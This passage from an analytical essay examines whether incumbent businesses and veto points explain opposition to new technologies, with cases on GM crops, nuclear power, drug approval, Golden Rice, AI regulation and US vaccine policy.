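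The Genetic Literacy Project says it financed the research independently, but it advocates for crop biotechnology. English wrote for the American Council on Science and Health, an ally in disputes over the technology. He complains that a journalist working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called both organizations Monsanto's "spies". This background doesn't affect the tax records, which anyone can check, but it helps explain the choice of what to count.

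Critics of the industry point to funding that doesn't appear in a list of campaign donations. Private contributions supplied nearly a quarter of agricultural research funding at America's land-grant universities by 2010, according to a report that Ruskin cites. He also describes companies using their control of seeds to limit research. In 2008 the seed company Syngenta withdrew a Minnesota entomologist's permission to test its insect-resistant maize, and he had to stop the study. In another case, Pioneer forbade researchers to publicize their finding that a GM maize it had developed was killing ladybirds.

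Ruskin's statistical evidence is weaker than these cases. He cites a 2011 review of 94 articles on the safety or nutritional value of GM products, which found that authors with conflicts of interest tended to reach favourable conclusions. The strong association was with authors who worked for the industry, so the review is weaker evidence about university scientists who only accept its grants. Companies might also publish mainly on products they already expect to pass. Ruskin also cites a survey in which 16 percent of scientists had changed a study under pressure from a funder, but the survey was not about crop research.

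Ruskin also has an interest in the dispute. He co-directs US Right to Know, which the tracker lists as an opponent of GM crops and which, according to English, takes money from the organic food industry.

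## Companies that gain when a rival technology is feared

Organic food companies have a commercial reason to fund groups such as US Right to Know. Organic standards forbid GM seed, so shoppers who distrust GM food may pay extra for organic. Insecticide makers have a similar reason to welcome alarm about crops that kill insects themselves. If many incumbents act on such reasons, businesses that the public never hears from may be partly responsible for the success of warnings about new technologies.

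### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the argument its usual name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and a few were afraid he would get rid of them.

Yandle explained this by comparing such rules to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they removed legal competition for a day. Yandle later argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that social regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter want it. The moral campaigners make the public case and monitor enforcement, while the businesses spend some of their expected profits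 on politicians. The businesses care most about the details of the rules; bootleggers, for example, would not have supported a ban on *drinking* on Sundays.

Yandle's best example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke. Plants had to install them even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states, so they had less reason to pay for cleaner coal. Eastern producers of high-sulphur coal and most environmental groups celebrated the law.

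Nearly every rule leaves some company better off, so a company's profit proves very little about why the rule exists. This makes the theory almost too easy to apply. Yandle wrote that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once someone explains the theory, and a later government economist, in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), called the phenomenon universal. Even the scrubber requirement has a more innocent explanation. Yandle had pointed out in 1983 that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes.

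The logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s show how hard it is to prove that a company that gained from a restriction helped bring it about. The restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal forest, and timber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres, saw its quarterly profit rise 81 percent. According to a newspaper report that Yandle cites, it had employed biologists to look for owl habitat, though not on its own timberland. The report is evidence that Weyerhaeuser did more than stand to gain, but it doesn't show that the courts and agencies would have left the forests open without the company's help.

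To show that a company made a difference, one would want evidence of several kinds:

- payments to the campaigners, large enough to change what they could do
- coordination, such as private meetings or shared drafts of a rule
- timing, with the campaign starting or growing after the company's support arrived
- a policy that would have failed without the company, perhaps because similar campaigns failed where no company stood to gain

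The last kind matters most and is the hardest to find.

Incumbents can campaign against a rival technology without moral allies. Calestous Juma's *Innovation and its enemies* describes a broader conflict between the need for innovation and the pressure to preserve continuity and social order, and margarine is one of its historical cases. American dairy farmers lobbied against margarine, raising fears about health and fraud without hiding their own interest. In 1886 Congress put a special tax on it, and some states required sellers to dye it pink.

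### Pesticide makers and GM seeds

Economists have developed the argument about incumbents most fully for GM crops. The main early varieties either made a protein that kills certain insects, called Bt after the bacterium it comes from, or survived a weedkiller that farmers could spray over the whole field. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, 2015) reports that farm chemical sales fell by 10 percent around 2000 as farmers bought GM seed instead. Many of the chemical companies that lost sales were European, while most of the companies selling GM seed were American.

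A hypothetical example shows how companies' location could affect whether a government bans a GM crop. Suppose a ban would save the country's pesticide makers €100 million a year and cost its shoppers €150 million in higher prices. If the government gives company profits twice the weight of shoppers' money, it counts €200 million in favour of the ban and €150 million against, and bans the crop. If the country also had seed companies that would lose €100 million, the total against would rise to €350 million and the government would allow the crop.

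Hochman, Graff and Zilberman (2012), in *The Political Economy of Controversial Technologies*, a conference draft, turned this reasoning into a formal model. A regulator chooses how severely to restrict a new product, weighing consumers' welfare, the profits of the old and new companies, and the environmental groups' satisfaction at influencing the debate. Public opinion enters as "goodwill", *G*, which runs from 0 to 1 and changes over time according to

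dG/dt = I(1 − G) − δG

Here *I* is the flow of information about the product, weighted toward reliable sources, and δ is the rate at which people forget. If *I* is positive and constant, goodwill settles at I/(I + δ). With *I* and δ both at 0.1, that is one half. If the flow of good news then halves, goodwill falls to one third, even though nobody has attacked the product.

Hochman and colleagues write that groups that stand to lose from lax rules will spread bad news. But in their equation for goodwill, the information comes only from the new company, the environmental groups and outside events. The old company affects the outcome through the weight the regulator gives to its profits. So the model shows how pesticide makers could have influenced governments, but not how they could have caused the public's fears.

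Zilberman and colleagues suggest only that loss aversion "may have motivated" European chemical companies to support restrictions on genetically modified crops, at least until they could catch up. They infer this from who stood to lose. They also give other reasons for Europe's hostility to the crops: mad cow disease, distrust of food regulators, dislike of American corporations, Monsanto's aggressive promotion, and the lack of any benefit shoppers could see.

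The timing fits those other reasons better. The European Union began approving GM crops in the mid-1990s and stopped approving new ones in 1999. Pesticide makers had much the same interests throughout, but public opinion changed a great deal. An earlier GM product, a slow-ripening tomato, had gone on sale in Europe with little objection. Chemical companies might have recognized the threat only after American farmers began planting Bt crops widely in the late 1990s, but the other reasons can explain the change in policy without this.

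### Who received the gains

GM seed companies had a lot to defend. In *Valuing product innovation*, Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry (2019) used data on American seed purchases from 1996 to 2011 to estimate the value of GM traits in maize and soybeans. They put it at $5.18 billion a year over the last five years of that period, of which seed manufacturers kept 56 percent, or about $2.9 billion. The working-paper version adds that seed companies did better from maize and farmers from soybeans.

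Earlier estimates disagree widely. The table gives the ranges from studies that the US Department of Agriculture collected in *Size and Distribution of Market Benefits From Adopting Biotech Crops* (2003). The remaining gains went to other countries.

| Crop | Seed and biotech companies | US farmers | US consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bt cotton, 1996–98 | 26–47% | 5–59% | 6–33% |
| Herbicide-tolerant soybeans, 1997 and 1999 | 10–45% | 20–77% | 4–17% |

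A single assumption can account for most of such a range. For soybeans in 1997, one team estimated that farmers received 77 percent of the gains if production responded weakly to prices, and 29 percent if it responded strongly. USDA estimated that, in the same year, seed and biotech companies received 30 percent of the gains from Bt cotton but 68 percent of those from soybeans. It estimated that consumers received 57 percent of the gains from herbicide-tolerant cotton.

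A benefit that is large in total may be too small for any one shopper to notice. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015), in *The Competing Policy Paradigms of Agricultural Biotechnology*, put the benefit of Bt technology to American consumers at more than half a billion dollars a year, or less than $2 each. As Olson would have predicted, the seed companies had reason to spend money defending GM crops, but shoppers did not. In Europe, the seed companies' share of the benefit would mostly have gone to foreign shareholders, so governments had less reason to listen to the companies.

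### Organic food companies

The evidence of companies funding advocacy against GM crops is stronger for the organic industry than for pesticide makers. Organic sellers openly helped fund California's failed 2012 campaign to require labels on GM food. Zilberman and colleagues report that Whole Foods, a grocery chain that built its brand on organic and natural food, also supported the measure, while the trade association of mainstream food manufacturers opposed it.

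Apel considers organic food the largest financial interest opposed to GM crops, and compares its worldwide sales of about $40 billion in 2007 with $6.8 billion for GM seed. These figures exaggerate what the organic industry had at stake. Most of its customers would have kept buying organic food even if governments had approved more GM crops, since many were also avoiding pesticides. His estimate that European buyers paid about €2.3 billion extra for non-GM soy in 2008 has the same problem, because some of that money covered the cost of keeping the two kinds of soy apart and was not profit.

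Organic farmers can also have an honest grievance. If pollen or seed from a neighbour's GM crop gets into their harvest, they may lose the higher price paid for organic food. A farmer who campaigns for stricter rules for this reason is both a bootlegger and a Baptist, and the theory offers no good way to separate the two roles.

Companies can benefit from campaigns against a rival technology without paying the campaigners or reaching any agreement with them. In the opinion piece *Counterproductive consequences of 'anti-GMO' activism*, Tagliabue (2018) argues that activists who believe they are fighting big business have helped other big businesses whose products do more environmental damage.

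### Companies that sold both pesticides and seeds

A chemical company that also sells GM seed can make up for lost insecticide sales with seed sales. A company that sells both a weedkiller and the crop that tolerates it, as Monsanto did, gains from both. If incumbents oppose technologies that threaten their sales, then opposition to GM crops should come mainly from chemical companies with no seed business, and should weaken as companies acquire one.

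India fits the first prediction. Its insecticide makers had no GM seed to sell, and Apel reports that they lobbied against Bt cotton and lost up to 70 percent of their sales in some regions after it arrived. The lobbying failed because farmers were already growing Bt cotton illegally on a large scale. In February 2010 the environment minister blocked a Bt variety of brinjal, or aubergine. Apel calculates that this crop threatened $240 million a year in pesticide sales (600,000 hectares at $400 of crop protection per hectare), which assumes that farmers would have stopped spraying altogether. The industry had a strong motive to stop both crops, but only the brinjal was blocked, so its lobbying can't be the whole explanation.

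Europe does not fit the second prediction. Apel names five multinationals able to afford the approval of new GM crops, and two of them, BASF and Syngenta, were European. In 2018 the German company Bayer bought Monsanto. By then Europe's chemical industry had good reason to want GM crops in European fields, yet farmers there still grow almost none. Defenders of the argument can reply that rules outlast the interests behind them. Zilberman and colleagues describe how shoppers and companies adapt to strict regulation and then resist changing it. That could explain why the restrictions survived, but it would explain their survival equally well if food scares had caused them.

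### Did GM companies benefit from the rules?

Apel also argues that the big GM seed companies profited from the restrictions on their own product. He puts the cost of getting one GM crop through regulation at $6 million to $15 million, which a multinational can afford but a university or small seed company usually can't. He calls the result a "perpetual patent" for the largest companies, one that covers the whole technology and lasts as long as the rules do.

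Bt cotton in India is good evidence for part of this. Monsanto and its Indian partner Mahyco won approval for their first Bt cotton in 2002. Graff and colleagues searched Indian patent records and found no patent in force on the gene. Other seed companies could therefore legally breed it into their own cotton, but each new variety needed its own safety approval. Rather than spend millions of rupees repeating the tests, nearly all of them paid Monsanto and Mahyco for permission to use the existing data. Regulators approved no competing Bt gene until 2006, so the approval process gave the two companies a near-monopoly for four years.

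Graff and colleagues go further and argue that leading companies benefit when public opinion stays negative, or at least uncertain. That is much harder to believe. Companies may like a costly approval process once they have passed it, but alarmed customers can still refuse the approved product. Monsanto gave up on GM potatoes after McDonald's, the largest buyer, declined to buy them, partly because activists threatened to picket. The GM companies and their allies later spent tens of millions of dollars to keep warning labels off food, which would make little sense if they found public doubt useful.

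### Oil and gas money in the nuclear dispute

The most cited payment in the nuclear dispute came from Robert O. Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield. In 1969 he gave the environmentalist David Brower money to help start Friends of the Earth, which became a leading opponent of nuclear power. Reported amounts range from $80,000 to $200,000. Oil competed with uranium as a fuel for power stations at the time, so Anderson may have had a commercial motive.

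Almost everything else about the gift counts against the idea that Anderson was trying to buy an ally. Brower already opposed the Diablo Canyon reactors, and his fight with the Sierra Club over its acceptance of the site was one reason he had lost his job as the club's director. Atlantic Richfield did nuclear work itself, as a contractor at the government's Hanford site in Washington State. And in 1970 Friends of the Earth joined a lawsuit to stop the Trans-Alaska pipeline, which Atlantic Richfield needed to bring its own oil to market.

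A much larger sum came from the natural gas industry. Time magazine reported in 2012 that the Sierra Club had accepted more than $25 million between 2007 and 2010, mostly from people connected with the gas company Chesapeake Energy. The money supported the club's campaign against coal, a rival of gas. Gas also competes with nuclear power, but the Sierra Club had opposed new reactors since 1974, so the gifts can't have caused that position, though they may have helped the club remain a strong organization.

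Fossil-fuel companies had a clearer effect on a dispute over subsidies. When Pennsylvania considered subsidizing its struggling reactors in the late 2010s, the state branch of the American Petroleum Institute joined a coalition called Citizens Against Nuclear Bailouts. The proposal stalled, and the remaining reactor at Three Mile Island closed in September 2019. The companies coordinated openly and got the result they wanted, although consumer groups and manufacturers wanted it too. The coalition campaigned on the cost to electricity customers rather than on fear of radiation.

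This explains little of the mass movement against nuclear power in the 1970s. Even the highest estimate of Anderson's gift is less than 5% of what the nuclear industry's side spent to defeat California's nuclear initiative in 1976. The local groups that blocked roads and challenged licences depended mainly on volunteers, many of whom also disliked oil companies.

### The capture charge against AI companies

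In AI, critics make the accusation against the technology's own developers, much as Apel did with GM seed companies. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed a US law for companies building the most advanced models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

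David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a technology investor, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported that December. The term usually means a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that hurt startups.

The charge is economically plausible. If assessments and tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales spends a thousandth of its revenue on them, while one with $40 million in sales spends half. Bt cotton in India shows that an approval system can protect the first company it approves, even if nobody designed it to.

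Unlike the scrubber law, which imposed its main cost on new power plants and spared existing ones, Amodei's plan would bind Anthropic from the start. Yandle lists exemptions like the scrubber law's among the signs of a bootlegger. Under the AI proposals, a government that could block training could block Anthropic's next model. But a delay that applies to every leading company hurts each of them less than a delay it faced alone, because none can use it to overtake another.

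Amodei answered the startup accusation in October 2025. He said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed to the company's support for a California law whose main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sam Altman of OpenAI had likewise told senators in 2023 that licensing should not stop small companies from innovating. These answers address the concern for most startups, but they are less reassuring to a company that hopes to become the next Anthropic, because it would face the full rules before it reached Anthropic's size.

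Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, which suggests that his concern is sincere. But sincere people can support rules that suit their company, and they may find those rules especially easy to believe in.

Big AI companies disagree about strict regulation, though they ought to agree if it plainly helped them. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026, which is a form of coordination. But Meta and OpenAI's own president, Greg Brockman, have funded election campaigns against stricter rules. Either these companies disagree about what serves their interests, or some of them are acting for reasons besides commercial interest.

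Researchers who study capture in AI mostly fear the opposite of what Sacks describes. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting by companies, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews don't measure how often companies succeed.

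In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use safety work to avoid oversight. By publishing their own evaluations and alignment methods, companies can steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Amodei is asking for binding law and outside testers, so his plan is not an example. It could become one if the testers had to rely on methods and thresholds that the companies had written.

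## Why blocking a technology is easier than getting it approved

Supporters of a technology that needs official permission have to win at all the stages of approval, so opponents can block it by stopping it at any one of them. This makes the task easier for a business that fears a rival technology, or for a citizens' group with hardly any money.

### One win against six

Suppose a project must pass six stages: a safety review, an environmental review, a council vote, a licence, a lawsuit and an appeal. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and the stages are independent, its chance of passing all six is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent. Opponents therefore have a 47 percent chance of stopping the project, even though they have only a 10 percent chance of winning at each stage. For the project to have a 90 percent chance overall, its chance of passing each stage would have to be more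 than 98 percent.

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of calculation famous in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. Hardly anybody opposed the programme, but Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that it needed. Even with a 99 percent chance of getting each one, it would have had slightly less than an even chance of getting them all.

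Yet many projects do get through. Elinor Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, pointed out that supporters can try again. If they get a second try, with the same odds, at any stage they lose, their chance of passing each of the six stages rises to 99 percent, and their chance of passing all six rises to 94 percent. Stages are also seldom independent. A judge who relies on a regulator's findings will usually agree with the regulator, and if the same evidence decides every stage, six are no harder to pass than one. Veto points therefore block the most projects when a refusal is final, when people with different concerns control different stages, or when trying again takes so long that the money runs out.

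Decision processes with many stages also protect whatever already exists. This puts new technologies at a disadvantage because they usually need permission, but withdrawing an old approval may take just as many stages.

### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can approve something harmful or refuse something useful. When it approves a harmful drug, everyone can see the victims, but patients who die for lack of a drug it refused seem to have died only of their disease. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings criticizing its approvals were too frequent to count.

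Approval rules often follow a disaster. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the law passed. He concluded that patients lost more from missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But he attributed nearly all of the fall to the law, although fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too. Many of the earlier drugs were also of little value. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 older products, it found nearly a third of them ineffective.

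In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. The researchers would accept a chance of about 25 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, and less than 2 percent for prostate cancer. These figures depend on how one compares side effects with disease, but they suggest that a single standard is too cautious for some patients and too lax for others.

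Officials do respond to people who want approval sooner, and a patient lobby makes the effects of a refusal more visible. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2002) studied review times for several hundred drugs. The FDA reviewed a drug faster when the disease it treated got more news coverage and when the richest organization representing patients with that disease had more money.

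Congress also put pressure on the FDA in 1992, when it let the agency charge companies fees and set deadlines for reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed some of the data. Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a clearer case. The FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the drug's one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that it worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, but patient advocates campaigned for approval and the FDA granted it in 2021. The manufacturer discontinued the drug in 2024. The bias toward caution is real, but its size varies a great deal depending on who is asking for approval.

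### Nuclear licences and the cost of waiting

For decades an American utility needed one federal licence to build a reactor and another to run it. Opponents could ask for a hearing on each and then go to court. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine environmental effects properly. The commission issued almost no licences for about 18 months while it changed its procedures.

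Regulators very rarely refused to license a nuclear plant. In January 1984, a licensing board refused an operating licence for the first time, to the Byron plant in Illinois, and Byron got its licence later that year. Opponents usually won delays, which are expensive when a company has borrowed to build. If a utility owes $4 billion on a finished reactor at 10 percent interest, a two-year wait adds $840 million to the debt.

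The Shoreham plant on Long Island is the best example of a true veto. After the accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an emergency plan for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in a plan. The owner finished the plant, at a cost of about $6 billion, but in 1989 agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar. Federal regulators granted a full licence that April, too late to save the plant. But a government that wants a project badly enough can remove a veto point. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire, but in 1987 the regulators decided that they could accept a utility's own plan if local governments would not cooperate, and Seabrook opened in 1990.

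None of this shows that licensing ended the American nuclear boom. Until 1973, electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in ten years. Growth then slowed to between 2 and 3 percent, a rate at which demand takes almost 30 years to double. Utilities no longer needed the reactors they had ordered to meet the faster growth. They cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, as well as many coal plants, which did not require nuclear licensing.

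Construction costs are harder to separate from regulation, because safety rules can force a builder to redo finished work. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. The cost of the containment building more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

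Two later projects come close to testing how reactors fare once they have permission. In 2012 regulators licensed two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, under rules that by then let one licence cover both building and operating. Neither project lacked permission after that, but Vogtle opened seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion, and the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned the new reactors in 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

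France is the best evidence that opponents' power to block plants held back nuclear power in the United States. French opponents had few hearings or courts that could stop a plant, and the state utility completed 58 reactors of largely American design by the end of the century. Its costs also rose, but much less than American costs. However, the French state was also willing to lend the money and keep ordering reactors, so the lack of veto points only partly explains its success. Licensing disputes probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build and ended a few projects, but weak demand would have ended most of the orders anyway.

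*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) calculates that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, assuming that fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the electricity. Applying its death rates to all the cancelled American reactors would overstate the harm of cancelling them, because many would have made electricity that nobody needed.

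### Europe's halt on GM crops

Under a 1990 European Union directive, a company applied to one member country for permission to sell a GM crop. If another country objected, the decision went to a vote of all the governments. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply.

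The voting rules made this a credible threat. Larger countries had more votes, and approval needed 62 out of 87, so 26 votes could prevent it. The five countries, with about a third of the EU's population, had 30. The rules still allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve a crop when the governments were deadlocked. It had done so with a GM maize in 1997, against the wishes of nearly every government, but after 1999 it chose not to do so again.

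The halt ended in 2004, once the new rules were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina had brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization, and in 2006 a panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

In 2001, one company applied to have its insect-resistant maize, known as 1507, approved for planting in the EU. When EU governments finally voted in 2014, 19 of the 28 opposed it, which was not enough to reject it under the weighted voting rules. The European Commission still did not let farmers plant it. Since 2015, each government has been able to ban the growing of an approved GM crop on its own territory without claiming that the crop is dangerous, and more than half of them soon did. The EU's 2026 law on gene-edited crops relaxes the rules for some newer plants but not for older GM crops such as 1507.

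The Commission has, however, approved dozens of GM crops for import as food or animal feed, usually after the same kind of deadlocked vote. European livestock farmers depend on imported soy, most of it GM, and would be affected at once if the supply stopped. No group had a comparable stake in growing maize 1507. The same voting rules therefore led to approvals for import but almost none for cultivation, because the Commission faced a group with a lot to lose only when it decided on imports.

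### Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors published the first version in 2000 and intended it for poor children who eat little besides rice. Vitamin A deficiency can blind these children and makes them more likely to die of infections.

In July 2021, the Philippines gave its government rice institute, PhilRice, a permit to grow Golden Rice commercially. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had also cleared the rice, according to *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice* by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. Those approvals covered eating the rice, not growing it in the Philippines.

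In October 2022 opponents of Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant, led by Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a *writ of kalikasan*, a legal remedy for threats to the environment. The case passed to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permits for both crops in April 2024. *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops* reports that the court pointed to a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The order covered field testing as well as commercial growing, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

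The appeals court modified its decision on 15 August 2024 but kept the ban on commercial growing, and PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. Arcalas (2024) reported the petition that November in *Lift ban on Golden Rice, High Court urged*. An earlier case on Bt eggplant gives little idea of how the Supreme Court might rule. The court stopped field trials in 2015 and reversed itself the next year, but only because the trials had finished and the permits had expired, as PhilRice's *SC reverses ruling on Bt ‘talong’ tests* explains.

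The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying Golden Rice comes from *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014), which put India's loss at about 1.4 million years of life over a decade, or some 140,000 a year. Stein, Sachdev and Qaim (2006) had estimated that India lost 2.3 million years of healthy life annually to vitamin A deficiency, and that Golden Rice could prevent between 9 and 59 percent of this. Even 9 percent would be about 207,000 years annually, so the 2014 estimate does not require the rice to work especially well.

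Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate treated Golden Rice as available from about 2000, but the first version contained very little beta-carotene. A version with much more appeared in 2005, and breeders then had to move the trait into varieties that farmers would plant. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in *Disembedding Grain* (2016) that poor yields in trials had delayed the rice more than activists had. The estimate for those years therefore includes delays that plant breeding would have caused anyway. Delays after July 2021 are easier to attribute to the opposition, because the Philippines had approved the rice and a court then stopped it.

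### The case for precaution

The Philippine court was applying the *precautionary principle*, which allows officials to act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require a product's maker to show that the product is safe.

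The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything, including doing nothing. Banning Golden Rice creates a risk of blindness, and allowing it creates some risk to other crops, so a rule against all uncertain risks gives no answer. In practice, people apply the rule to whichever risk they already have in mind, which is usually the new one.

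The best defence of making approval harder than blocking is that some damage can't be undone. Suppose a new crop would bring $10 million a year for 20 years, but has a 10 percent chance of spreading and doing permanent damage worth *D*. A one-year trial would show whether it is harmful. Waiting for the trial costs a year of benefits in the 90 percent of cases where the crop is harmless, or $9 million on average, and avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × *D*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if *D* is more than $90 million, even though the crop is probably safe. If farmers could remove the crop after one bad season, they could learn by planting it, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

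The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave a related defence of precaution in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) for cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities. He would guard against the worst outcome only if it is unacceptable and people care relatively little about the gains they give up. Golden Rice would not meet the second condition for parents of malnourished children, because they would care about losing its benefits.

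The numerical defence also supports a delay only if it produces evidence. If the trial took ten years, the average cost of waiting would rise to $90 million, and the damage would have to exceed $900 million to justify the wait. If nobody ran a trial, waiting would only postpone the same decision. The Philippine order of April 2024 stopped field tests as well as farming, which prevented researchers from collecting some of the evidence that could end the delay.

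### American vaccine policy since 2025

In the United States, critics of vaccines have recently been the ones asking for change. In June 2025, four months after becoming health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices and replaced them with his own choices. The FDA licenses vaccines, and the committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get them. That advice influences insurance coverage. The committee also decides which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme covers, according to *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), an article in IDSA Reporter, a news site of the Infectious Diseases Society of America.

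In September 2025 the new committee voted against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). It later weakened the advice on hepatitis B shots for newborns and on Covid-19 shots. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting even the new committee. It dropped the vaccines for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), Covid-19, flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B and rotavirus (Mosbergen, 2026, *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*). The CDC would still have recommended them for children at high risk, and parents of other children could have chosen them after talking to a doctor.

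The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, stopped most of this. He found that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, describes what the administration chose to appeal:

| Change | Murphy's order | Appealed? |
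|---|---|---|
| New committee members | Barred 13 from serving | Yes; judges heard the case on 6 October |
| The new committee's votes | Set them aside | No |
| Cut from 17 to 11 routine vaccines | Blocked it | No |

By August the schedule was back to its July 2025 version. It recommends routine vaccines against 16 diseases and leaves the decision about Covid-19 shots for healthy children to families and their doctors.

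President Trump has tried to get around the ruling. In May he signed an order telling the CDC to move toward fewer childhood vaccines (CBS News, *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*). A second order, signed on 10 August, also called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, which nobody sells for children in the United States (Swenson and Binkley, 2026, *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines*). An executive order cannot change the schedule by itself, and states, not the federal government, decide which vaccines schoolchildren must have. Two weeks after the second order, Kennedy asked for public comment on reclassifying childhood vaccines (Dunleavy, 2026, *After Trump order, RFK Jr. seeks input on US pediatric vaccine recommendations*). That might give a future change a better chance in court.

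Kennedy has had more success where he needed nobody's consent. In August 2025 his department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind the main American Covid-19 shots. This October it announced a clinic for people who fall ill after vaccination and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting such illnesses to a federal database, according to *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial* by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. A report to that database does not show that the vaccine caused the illness. Paying for reports may uncover real injuries, but it will also make suspected injuries easier to count, while the children whom vaccines kept healthy will remain just as hard to identify.

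The court order that protected the old schedule has also held up new vaccines. By 6 October the committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The government's lawyer said that a court might block any new members too. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the FDA had recently approved a flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults, but the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stalled. Medical societies have published their own advice, but they cannot decide what Vaccines for Children covers. In November Kennedy's department was still accepting nominations for new members, with a deadline of 31 December. A charter it issued in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines, so even a full committee may have less power to get a new vaccine into use.

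## When advocates of benefits win

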